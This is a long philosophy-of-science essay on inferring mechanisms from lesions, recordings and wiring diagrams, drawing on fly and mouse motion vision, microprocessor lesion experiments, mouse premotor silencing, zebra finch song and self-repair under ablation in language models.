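All of this assumes that "spatial memory" and "LTP" refer to the same things from one experiment to the next. Sullivan (2009), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, doubts that they do. Each laboratory defines an effect for its own purposes when it decides how to produce it, how to measure it and how large a change counts as its presence. One of her examples is a study of whether mice recognise one another. An adult mouse met a young one for two minutes, met it again 24 hours later, and showed that it remembered by investigating it less. Seven mutant mice that lacked two forms of the protein CREB did not show this drop. Sullivan argues that the mutation may explain that laboratory's data but does not automatically explain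 what another laboratory finds with different intervals, let alone social memory in general. She makes a similar case against Craver's claim that different fields are filling in one shared mechanism.

The research on place learning gives her some support. In the same brain region of the same mice, stimulation at 250 pulses per second produced LTP but stimulation at 100 did not, so even "LTP in CA1" covers at least two processes. Whether AP5 impairs a rat in the water maze depends on what the rat learned beforehand.

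Craver's 2002 paper begins to answer Sullivan's objection, although he wrote it before she raised it. He regards variety in methods as a strength, because recording, disabling and enhancing have different weaknesses, and a conclusion that all of them support is unlikely to be an artefact of any one. This helps only if the experiments concern the same phenomenon, which is what Sullivan questions. His 2007 book provides a better reply. There he allows that scientists may begin with the wrong phenomenon and have to split it when its supposed instances turn out to have different mechanisms. Differences between protocols are one way researchers discover that they need to do so. Finding a platform for the first time, finding it after it has moved and resisting a nearby decoy all looked like tests of spatial memory until experimenters removed the receptors and found that this affected performance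 on the three tasks differently.

A difference in results is not enough to justify splitting, though. In the two-beacon task, rats given AP5 did badly even when they started halfway between the beacons, whereas Bannerman's mice learned normally from there. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the drug spread further than the deletion, or that rats and mice approach the task differently. Testing both the drug and the deletion in mice, with one protocol, could help decide between these explanations.

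## How flies and mice detect the direction of motion

Research on spatial memory has relied mostly on disabling parts. Researchers who study how fruit flies see motion also have a wiring diagram showing the number of synapses between individual cells. This makes their work, which began with studies of behaviour, a good test of how far evidence about organisation can narrow down a mechanism.

A light-sensitive cell in an insect's eye responds the same way to a bright bar whether the bar moves left or right, so the insect can detect the direction only by comparing signals from neighbouring cells over time. In 1956 Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a model of this comparison, based on how a beetle, *Chlorophanus viridis*, turned as it walked on a spherical maze of Y-shaped junctions. Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019), in *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, describe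 this model and a variant that Horace Barlow and William Levick developed in the 1960s to explain recordings from the rabbit's retina.

### Multiplication or veto

A Hassenstein–Reichardt detector looks at two neighbouring points and has two mirror-image halves. One half delays the signal from the left-hand point and multiplies it by the current signal from the right-hand point. The other half delays the right-hand signal instead. The output is the difference between the two products:

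$$R(t) = a(t-\delta)\,b(t) - a(t)\,b(t-\delta)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the brightness signals from the left and right points, and $\delta$ is the delay. (The original model uses a filter that also smears the signal out, but a pure delay is easier to follow.)

Suppose that $\delta$ is 50 milliseconds and that each flash of light produces a momentary signal of 1. A flash on the left at time 0 and another on the right at 50 milliseconds imitate rightward motion. The delayed left signal reaches its multiplier at 50 milliseconds, together with the right signal, so their product is 1. In the other half, the left signal arrives at 0 and the delayed right signal at 100 milliseconds, so the product stays at 0. The output is 1 − 0 = 1. If the right flash comes 50 milliseconds before the left, the two products are exchanged and the output is 0 − 1 = −1.

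A Barlow–Levick detector for rightward motion passes on the signal from the left unless a delayed signal from the right arrives at the same moment and vetoes it. With rightward flashes, the left signal gets through at time 0 and the veto arrives at 100 milliseconds, too late to block it. With leftward flashes, the left signal and the veto both arrive at 50 milliseconds, and the detector stays silent.

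| Flashes | Hassenstein–Reichardt, rightward half | Hassenstein–Reichardt, full detector | Barlow–Levick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then left | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Both designs need inputs from at least two places, a difference in delay, and a way of combining signals other than simple addition. If the detector only added its inputs, its total response would be the same for both directions.

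The designs differ in how the response to a pair of flashes compares with the sum of the responses to each flash alone. Multiplication makes the response larger than this sum when the flashes follow the preferred direction, which is called preferred-direction enhancement. A veto makes the response smaller than the sum when the flashes follow the opposite, or null, direction, which is called null-direction suppression.

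### The cells that compute direction

Flies have large neurons called tangential cells, whose voltage rises when the scene moves one way and falls when it moves the other, much like the output of the full Hassenstein–Reichardt detector. But a tangential cell pools signals from a large part of the visual field, so the local comparison has to happen in the smaller cells that feed it. Anatomists had catalogued nearly all of these smaller cells, but their size made them hard to record from for decades. Genetic tools then let experimenters make a single type of cell light up when active, or block its signals to other cells.

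According to Borst and colleagues, the cells form two parallel pathways, one for brightening (ON) and one for dimming (OFF). T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, tuned to upward, downward, forward and backward motion. When experimenters blocked T4 and T5 together, the tangential cells stopped responding to motion and walking flies no longer turned with a moving scene. Blocking T4 alone removed only the responses to bright edges, and blocking T5 alone removed only those to dark edges. Apart from neighbouring T4 and T5 cells, none of the cells that provide input to T4 and T5 prefers a direction.

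These results exclude any mechanism that computes direction before the signal reaches T4 and T5. Other experiments ruled out a literal reading of the Hassenstein–Reichardt model, in which every local detector subtracts one direction's signal from the other's. In the fly, inhibitory neurons receive input from T4 and T5 cells tuned to one direction and inhibit tangential cells tuned to the opposite direction. When experimenters silenced these neurons, the tangential cells still responded to their preferred direction, but their voltage no longer fell during motion the other way. The fly therefore subtracts opposite directions only at the stage where it pools many local signals.

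Electron microscopy then showed where each input contacts a T4 cell. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the visual field of an input called Mi9 first, then those of Mi1 and Tm3, and finally those of a group that includes Mi4. Mi9 and Mi4 respond slowly, while Mi1 and Tm3 respond fast. A combination of the two-input models fits this row of three input groups, but neither model does alone. Jürgen Haag and colleagues tested this by flashing light through a telescope at individual facets of the fly's eye while measuring calcium in T4 cells. They found enhancement on the side where Mi9 connects and suppression on the side where Mi4 connects.

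The evidence is less consistent when experimenters measure voltage. Eyal Gruntman and colleagues found no preferred-direction enhancement in the voltage of T4 cells. Another group, using a voltage indicator, found neither enhancement nor suppression, and suggested that both effects arise later, when the cell converts voltage into a calcium signal. The wiring is consistent with the effects arising at either stage.

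### How a T4 cell can multiply

Another apparent problem with the three-input model is that Mi9 should amplify the central signal, but it releases glutamate, which inhibits T4. *Conditional protein tagging methods reveal highly specific subcellular distribution of ion channels* notes this contradiction. Borst had suggested a solution in *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision*. Mi9 is active in the dark and falls silent when light reaches it, so a bright edge would first remove the inhibition and then excite T4.

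Removing inhibition can amplify excitation because open channels let current leak out of the cell. If we measure voltage from rest and assume that inhibition and leak both pull the cell towards rest, the steady voltage is

$$V = \frac{g_E E}{g_E + g_I + g_L}$$

where $g_E$, $g_I$ and $g_L$ are the conductances of the excitatory, inhibitory and leak channels, and $E$ is the voltage towards which excitation pulls. Let $E$ be 60 millivolts and each conductance 1. Excitation then raises the voltage by 20 millivolts. Removing the inhibition on its own does nothing, because the cell is already at rest. Doing both raises the voltage by 30 millivolts, which is more than the two separate effects added together.

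Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* by recording directly from T4 cells and their inputs in living flies. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the cell's electrical resistance rose to about 147 per cent of its initial value just before the voltage went up. The resistance did not peak in this way for dark edges or for motion in the opposite direction. The researchers then reduced the amount of GluClα, the channel through which glutamate inhibits T4. The response to motion 60 degrees away from the preferred direction was about 73 per cent of the maximum in normal cells and about 90 per cent in the altered cells.

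The altered flies turned too strongly in response to bright edges but normally in response to dark ones. This is good evidence that release from inhibition contributes to T4's directional tuning. It seems to work mainly by suppressing responses to the wrong directions, which may explain why flies turned slightly more, rather than less, when earlier experimenters silenced Mi9.

The explanation doesn't extend even to T5, T4's counterpart in the OFF pathway. T5 has GluClα only at its output end, and the input on its preferred side is excitatory, so if T5 multiplies its inputs, it must do so in another way.

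### A network with the fly's wiring

These discoveries took decades of recordings. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked how much of this they could have predicted from the wiring diagram (the connectome) and a guess about what the circuit is for.

They simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections, in a grid of 721 columns that matches the facets of the eye. The voltage $V_i$ of each neuron follows

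$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j) + e_i$$

The time constant $\tau_i$ determines how quickly neuron $i$ responds, and $e_i$ is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive. The function $f$ replaces negative values with zero. Neuron $j$ makes $N_{ij}$ synapses onto neuron $i$, each with strength $\alpha_{ij}$, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition.

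The synapse counts came from the connectome, and most of the signs came from data on gene activity. Cells of the same type shared their remaining properties, which left 734 unknown numbers: 65 resting voltages, 65 time constants (one very large cell counts as two types) and 604 synapse strengths. Without the connectome, a network that repeated the same pattern in every column would have had about three million unknown numbers.

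The researchers set the 734 numbers by training the network to estimate how each part of the image was moving in clips from an animated film. The training used no recordings from real flies. A separate decoder turned the simulated activity into an estimate. It received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself. The researchers trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten that did best on the task with 26 experimental studies.

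The median prediction matched the ON or OFF preference of all 32 cell types for which experiments had established one. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are direction-selective and that the non-directional cells providing input to them lack this tuning.

Lappalainen and colleagues removed some of the information to find out where this success came from. In one set of networks, they kept the full wiring but gave the cells random properties and trained only the decoder. In another, they kept the task, the list of which cells connect and the signs of those connections, but set the synapse counts by training.

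| What the networks had | ON or OFF preference | Whether T4 and T5 prefer a direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and task training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random cell properties | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Task training, connections and signs, no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

Training on the task therefore contributed little to the 32 correct preferences. This is probably because each inhibitory synapse turns an increase into a decrease, so the signs along a cell's input routes largely determine whether it responds to light or dark. Direction also depends on timing, and a wiring diagram doesn't record how quickly cells respond. Training on motion supplied that information. But networks built with only the connections between *types* of cell, rather than detailed wiring, predicted activity poorly even after training.

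The wiring and the task together still left several candidates. In some of the 50 networks, the T4c cell preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies. In others it preferred downward motion, and in the rest it had no preference. The average task errors of the three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the upward group's error was the lowest, but by less than half a per cent. The upward and downward groups also gave Mi4 and Mi9 opposite preferences for light and dark. A single recording from T4c would therefore be enough to choose between the groups, and would also establish which preferences Mi4 and Mi9 have.

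The model also makes a wrong prediction about Tm4, one of T5's inputs. In the best group of networks, Tm4's voltage rises in response to a flash, when it should fall. The supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* reports that the automatic reconstruction missed some of the asymmetry in the connections from Tm9 to T5, so the researchers replaced the reconstructed values by hand with published ones. Because a motion detector needs asymmetric inputs, this correction may have contributed to the model's success with T5.

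A more serious limitation is that the simulated synapses only add their effects. The network therefore can't reproduce the change in resistance that Groschner and colleagues measured, and it detects direction mainly through the timing of inhibition from Mi4. It still matches a wide range of recordings, even though it leaves out a step that real T4 cells use. A match between simulated and recorded responses is therefore good evidence for the cells' roles, but much weaker evidence for how any one cell combines its inputs.

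### When wiring settles the activity

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because the fly's neurons connect to few of their possible partners. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each network, they built a copy with the same connections but not their strengths, and trained it on the same task. The activity of matching neurons in the two networks had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 per cent did.

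The number of connection strengths left to find explains much of the difference. Two neighbouring layers of 128 neurons have 16,384 possible connections. If only 10 per cent exist, the wiring diagram sets about 14,700 strengths to zero and leaves about 1,600 to find. At 80 per cent there are about 13,100 to find, so training can reach many more solutions to the task. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring. The fly model falls between having only the wiring and having estimates of every strength, because synapse counts indicate relative strengths within a pair of cell types but not absolute ones.

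The digit networks pass signals in one direction only, whereas many brain circuits contain loops. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied networks with loops. They gave a "student" network the same wiring as a "teacher" but not the properties of its individual neurons, and found that the student could often perform the teacher's task with different internal activity. Similarly, in some biological circuits, many combinations of cell properties produce the same rhythm. Training the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons removed the ambiguity in the student's activity.

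*Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025), a conference abstract, reports tests on two circuits with real fly wiring, one that controls movement in larvae and one that tracks which way an adult is facing. The number of recordings needed to predict the activity of the other neurons depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, not on the number of neurons. A large circuit whose cells all follow a few shared patterns might therefore need only a few recordings. Without the wiring diagram, the student network could not predict the other neurons' activity from the same recordings.

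More recent work has extended the approach, but it still needs evidence beyond the wiring. *Connectomes*, a review, points out that simulations based on wiring still have to assume how synapse counts translate into connection strengths, and often have to infer from predicted transmitters whether synapses are excitatory or inhibitory. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes networks based on the wiring of the mouse's visual cortex that outperform unconstrained ones on decision tasks, but better performance doesn't show that a network uses the brain's mechanism.

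A more demanding test is to predict what happens when an experimenter interferes with the circuit. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues found in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* that networks with biological constraints were better than standard networks at predicting the effects of switching cells on or off with light.

Researchers can sometimes predict what cells do from their wiring without training a model on a task. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the fly's connections that six cell types respond to the local orientation of what the fly sees and help it recognise shapes. Recordings from those cells could test this.

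### The mouse's arrangement

Mice detect motion in the retina, using very different parts from those flies use. In *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, the philosopher Michael Anderson reviews the evidence on starburst amacrine cells. These cells have no axon, and their branches spread out from the cell body in all directions. Each branch works almost independently and releases its transmitters when light moves along it from the cell body towards the tip.

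This preference arises partly because starburst cells inhibit their neighbours. When light moves inwards along a branch, inhibition from a neighbour arrives before the excitation and cancels it. But the branches still preferred outward motion when experimenters blocked this inhibition with drugs, so inhibition cannot be the whole explanation. Calcium channels within the branch also amplify the response.

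The wiring of the bipolar cells, which carry signals from the photoreceptors, may contribute too. Kohler, in *Carving the Brain at its Joints*, describes a 2014 study in which Jinseop Kim, Sebastian Seung and colleagues traced the connections between bipolar cells and starburst cells in the mouse. One type of bipolar cell connects mostly near the starburst cell's body and responds at least 50 milliseconds later than another type, which connects mostly further out. If the delay is 50 milliseconds and light moving outwards takes the same time to pass from the inner cell to the outer one, their signals coincide. If the light moves inwards at the same speed, the signals arrive 100 milliseconds apart.

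Ganglion cells, which send signals from the eye to the brain, get their direction preference from the starburst cells. Starburst branches inhibit ganglion cells that prefer the opposite direction. This resembles the veto that Barlow and Levick proposed, except that the inhibition already depends on direction when it reaches the ganglion cell. When experimenters removed the starburst cells, the ganglion cells lost their preference altogether.

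A fly's T4 cell and a mouse's starburst branch both compare signals with different delays, as any motion detector must, but the fly findings otherwise do little to settle how the mouse does it. T4's release from glutamate inhibition is about equally likely whether starburst cells rely mainly on the timing of bipolar cell signals, on inhibition from their neighbours or on their own calcium channels, so it gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations. The fly's connectome does not help to choose between them either. Even with a complete account of T4, researchers would still need evidence from the mouse's retina, just as they need separate evidence for the fly's T5 cells.

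### Contributors outside the system

Neighbouring starburst cells help to make a branch direction-selective, but they are not parts of the branch. Anderson thinks this is a problem for Craver and Bechtel's account, in which the components that explain a behaviour are parts of the whole that shows it. He distinguishes the system that shows the behaviour, here the branch, from the mechanism responsible for it, which also includes bipolar cells and other starburst cells. The mechanism extends beyond the system and is not a component of it.

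He calls the relation between them an enabling constraint, meaning a physical relationship in which some entities, or a whole mechanism, change the relative probabilities of the possible functional outcomes of a system's activity. The entities may be at the same level as the system or a different one. "Constraint" here means an influence on what the system does, not a finding that narrows down explanations of it. The constraint is "enabling" because it suppresses some responses and so lets the branch distinguish directions, which it would otherwise do less well or not at all.

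Kohler replies that we can redraw the boundary of the system. Scientists often attribute a function to one part at first and later discover that a larger network performs it. In the model Kim and colleagues proposed, no element is direction-selective by itself, so Kohler treats the whole circuit as the system. Everything that contributes to direction selectivity is then part of the system, and the standard account applies.

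Anderson anticipated this move and gives several reasons against it. Neuroscientists speak of direction-selective branches, not direction-selective networks. The network has no preferred direction, since the same cells help one branch detect leftward motion and another detect rightward motion. A branch also still prefers outward motion when its neighbours cannot inhibit it. Inhibition only helps the branch to be selective, so it would be odd to say that restoring it stops the branch from being selective and makes it a mere indicator of the network's selectivity.

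Replying to Kohler in *Functional Attributions and Functional Architecture*, Anderson (2015) accepts that the standard account can accommodate the case, but thinks it then blurs a real difference between ways a system can depend on other things. He suggests that the choice may depend on whether we expect the brain to be mostly a hierarchy of separate components.

Kohler's solution seems good enough for starburst cells if we specify which behaviour we want to explain. A circuit can make one branch release transmitter in response to outward motion, even if it also produces the opposite preference elsewhere. Anderson's point applies more strongly to the ganglion cell, which can still fire without starburst cells but has no known directional mechanism of its own. An experimenter who studied only that cell's channels and membranes could describe them completely and still not know why the cell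 prefers one direction.

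## What disabling the parts of a microprocessor shows

Because engineers designed the microprocessor, an explanation of how it works can be checked against a known answer, unlike an explanation of the fly's eye or the rat's hippocampus. Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore used a chip to test the methods of neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They recorded from its parts, disabled them one at a time, and compared what they learned with what electrical engineering students know about such chips.

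The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. An earlier team had removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon under microscopes and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, the chip's electrical switches. A simulation based on the resulting wiring diagram could run the original games. Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviours.

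### Transistors that stop only one game

The researchers took each transistor in turn, forced its input high so that the switch stayed on, and then started each game. A game passed if the chip drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the diagram.)

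The games differ in the programs stored in memory, and no part of the chip is devoted to any one game. Its transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, such as adding binary digits. Jonas and Kording are not serious when they suggest that there may be a Donkey Kong transistor. But a neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that were each necessary for just one behaviour might well conclude that each neuron was specialised for that behaviour.

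A fault in a general-purpose part can stop only one game. Suppose a faulty adder loses the digit carried from the eights column to the sixteens column. It still adds 5 and 2 correctly, because 0101 + 0010 = 0111 doesn't need that carry. But 9 + 8, or 1001 + 1000, should give 10001 (17), and it gives 00001 (1). If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first frame, the fault stops only Donkey Kong during the test. The other games might fail a minute later, after the test has ended.

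A chip with special circuits for each game would have transistors that stop only one game when disabled, but so could a chip with shared circuits that the games use differently. Finding 186 such transistors is therefore only weak evidence for special circuits. The 1,565 transistors that stopped no game when disabled are not necessarily useless, since the games may not have needed them while starting up.

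Forcing a transistor on also differs from removing it. A transistor stuck on can hold a shared wire at the wrong voltage and corrupt signals between parts that don't otherwise depend on it. Some of the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game when disabled may have done so this way.

### Gates, registers and the instruction cycle

Engineers understand the chip through several levels between the transistor and the game. A few transistors form a gate, such as a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Several gates form a one-bit adder, which adds binary digits and passes on any carry, and a row of these adds whole bytes. Other circuits, called registers, store one byte each. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch on the right circuits, and carries it out.

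An experimenter who knows about these levels can design a much better lesion. If she suspects that some transistors form an adder, she can run a program that only adds, disable one of the transistors and look at the wrong answers. A lost carry from the eights column would make every sum that needs this carry 16 too low and leave all other sums correct. A fault in the circuit that fetches instructions would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Jonas and Kording likewise think their lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

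The other methods also failed to reveal these intermediate levels. Five transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of them was directly related to it. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into several types, though the chip has only one physical type. Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall.

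The wiring diagram didn't solve the problem either, although it was more useful here than in the fly. The fly modellers had to estimate the properties of each cell type, whereas engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. The simulation could therefore reproduce the activity of every transistor, but someone could run it and still not know that the chip contains an adder.

### Whether the comparison with brains is fair

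Jonas and Kording acknowledge the obvious objection that brains differ from chips. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, work in parallel and are products of evolution. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one type of transistor, while the brain has hundreds of types of neuron. The chip also does the same thing every time, and experimenters can manipulate any part of it.

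The chip is a counterexample to the idea that enough data and standard analysis will yield understanding, but it doesn't show how badly the same methods do on brains. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that recording from single cells may be more informative where neighbouring neurons share a function, but they suspect that brain areas are less uniform than they look.

A critic could also say that the experiments were poor because starting a video game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording largely agree, but argue that neuroscientists have the same problem, since it is extremely hard to find a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain. Their argument seems too pessimistic about the best experiments. Researchers who gave rats AP5 compared hidden platforms with visible ones to separate learning a place from seeing and swimming. Others blocked T4 and T5 cells separately and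 found that flies need them for different kinds of edge. In both cases the experimenters had rival explanations in mind. The chip experiment is better evidence against disabling parts without rival explanations in mind than against lesions in general.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a part's causal relevance (whether the behaviour changes when the part stops working normally) from its causal role (the operation the part performs). A well-controlled ablation can establish relevance but not, by itself, the role. Even Craver's mutual manipulability only shows that a part belongs to the mechanism. To find the role, researchers need an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results.

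### Silencing one hemisphere or both

An experiment on mice shows how a set of interventions can distinguish between such accounts. In the laboratory's standard task, a mouse uses its whiskers to feel whether a pole is further forward or further back, waits a second or two, and then licks left or right for water. During the wait, neurons in the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area at the front of each hemisphere, fire differently depending on which way the mouse is about to lick.

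Hu and colleagues list three ways the brain might maintain this plan: activity within one hemisphere, redundant activity in both, or activity in each hemisphere that depends on the other. Recordings alone cannot easily distinguish these, because the plan could appear in both hemispheres in every case. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, instead used light to briefly silence the area in one or both hemispheres. They also cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, in some mice.

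Simple versions of the three organisations lead to different predictions. The table also includes a fourth possibility, that some other brain area stores the plan and supplies it to both sides.

| Organisation | One side silenced | Both sides silenced | Fibres cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side works alone | Silenced side does not recover | No recovery | Both sides keep the plan |
| Each side needs the other | No recovery | No recovery | Both sides lose the plan |
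| Two copies that can restore each other | Silenced side recovers | No recovery | Both sides keep the plan |
| Another area supplies the plan | Silenced side recovers | Both sides recover | Both sides keep the plan |
| **What happened** | **Silenced side recovered** | **No recovery** | **Both sides kept the plan** |

The three results can all be explained only if there are two copies that can restore each other. No single experiment would have been enough to show this. For example, recovery after silencing one side could also have come from another brain area, but silencing both sides made that much less likely.

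The result does not hold for every mouse. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres at once while silencing one. In some mice, each side kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side abolished the plan on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice recovered poorly when the experimenters silenced the left.

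The task seems to shape this asymmetry. The pole normally touched the whiskers on the right, which send their signals mainly to the left hemisphere. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere became dominant. Li and colleagues ruled out some organisations for the mice and task they studied, but a different animal or a pole on the other side may require a different explanation.

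### When silencing and lesions disagree

How suddenly a part stops working can also change how important it appears. Each adult male zebra finch sings its own learned song. Researchers think the song's timing comes from a brain area called HVC, which receives excitation from another area called Nif. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before.

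The researchers then temporarily switched Nif off in five birds by injecting muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. Nif seems essential to adult song from the drug results alone, whereas the lesions alone suggest that it contributes nothing.

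To find the explanation, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80 per cent of it, activity in HVC dropped immediately and some of the first songs were badly distorted. HVC's activity between songs recovered over the following hours, and the song was reliably normal by the second day.

HVC apparently adjusted to losing its usual input from Nif. The researchers modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons makes the next one fire. Without input from Nif, many simulated neurons failed to reach their firing threshold, so the chain slowed and often stopped early. It recovered when the neurons gradually lowered their thresholds. Real birds sang more slowly and broke off more often after the lesion, as the model predicted. However, other adjustments could also explain the recovery.

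Otchy and colleagues call a part *permissive* if a behaviour depends on its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. An *instructive* part provides information or a computation not available elsewhere. Nif appears to be permissive for adult song, rather like the calculator's battery, except that HVC can adjust to the loss of Nif.

Other circuits could have learned to perform Nif's function after the lesion, but they are unlikely to have done so through practice, because the birds with lesions on both sides had not sung in the meantime and each one's own song returned. The researchers found a similar pattern in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. One rat performed badly while muscimol silenced part of its motor cortex, but performed normally ten days after the researchers destroyed that area.

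Later work suggests that duration also matters. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that using light to disturb Nif's connections to HVC for 200 milliseconds during singing caused no detectable change in the four birds' songs. The disturbance may have been too short, or it may have affected fewer signals than the drug did.

A behaviour can also recover without the mechanism returning to normal. According to *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently muting many of HVC's inhibitory neurons disrupted song for 30 to 90 days. The birds eventually sang almost as before, but some of HVC's activity while they were not singing remained abnormal.

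### Language models that seem to repair themselves

A language model's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so it cannot adjust over several days as HVC did. Its later layers can still respond differently as soon as an earlier output is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts during training, so training with missing parts cannot explain it.

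Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes. One is the change in the head's direct effect, $\Delta DE$, where the direct effect is the amount that the head itself adds to the logit of the correct next token. The other is the change in the logit as a whole. The difference between them is the self-repair:

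$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, ablating it typically makes $\Delta DE$ about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The fall in the logit is then less than half of the head's direct effect.

Some of this repair doesn't involve any other head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scaling factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other part responds, the logit changes by

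$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, $S/S'$ is 1.02 and $\Delta DE$ is −0.5. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, because a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

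Repair can also come from a later part that was partly cancelling the head's effect. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found neurons like this in the last MLP layer, but different ones mattered for different tokens. The amount of repair also varied greatly, and some ablations improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They still think ablation can identify the most important heads, because partial repair will not hide such large effects, but it may misclassify borderline ones.

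Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for a single explanation, opposition that was present before the ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal that separated the two answers. The researchers varied the strength of this signal, $\lambda$, from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer), and measured how much each later part contributed to the correct answer.

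A backup that switches on only when the signal fails should contribute a constant amount until some threshold and then suddenly more. Most of the later parts instead followed a roughly straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $a$ is the part's contribution when the signal is absent, and the slope $\gamma$ is the effect of the signal on that contribution. Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A part with a negative slope opposes the answer more strongly as the signal gets stronger, so weakening the signal reduces this opposition without the models needing to detect any damage.

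This is strong evidence about the true-or-false task, but it seems too narrow to explain self-repair in general. In the four models, Ahmad and colleagues tested only parts linked to words about truth and falsity, and only at the position of the answer. They also tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller language model, on completing a sentence with the right name. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a similar line, all with negative slopes. In the true-or-false task, they attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the response to rescaling. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because deleting a signal usually shrinks the residual stream, while replacing it with its opposite may not.

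Disabling parts together can reveal backups that single ablations miss. In an example from *Methods matter*, permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus impairs an animal's control of rapid eye movements only temporarily, but damage to both causes a lasting deficit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies the same idea to GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", certain heads copy the name "Mary" into the answer. Eight other heads are known backups for them.

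When the researchers ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, the backups looked unimportant. A randomly chosen backup had a 60 per cent chance of ranking above a randomly chosen head that was neither a backup nor one of the three main copying heads. When they ranked heads by how much their importance grew after the main three were ablated, the chance rose to 94 per cent. This second ranking shows which heads matter once the main three are gone, but a head could rank highly either by copying the name or by no longer suppressing it. To tell which, researchers have to compare what the head adds to the residual stream before and after the ablation.

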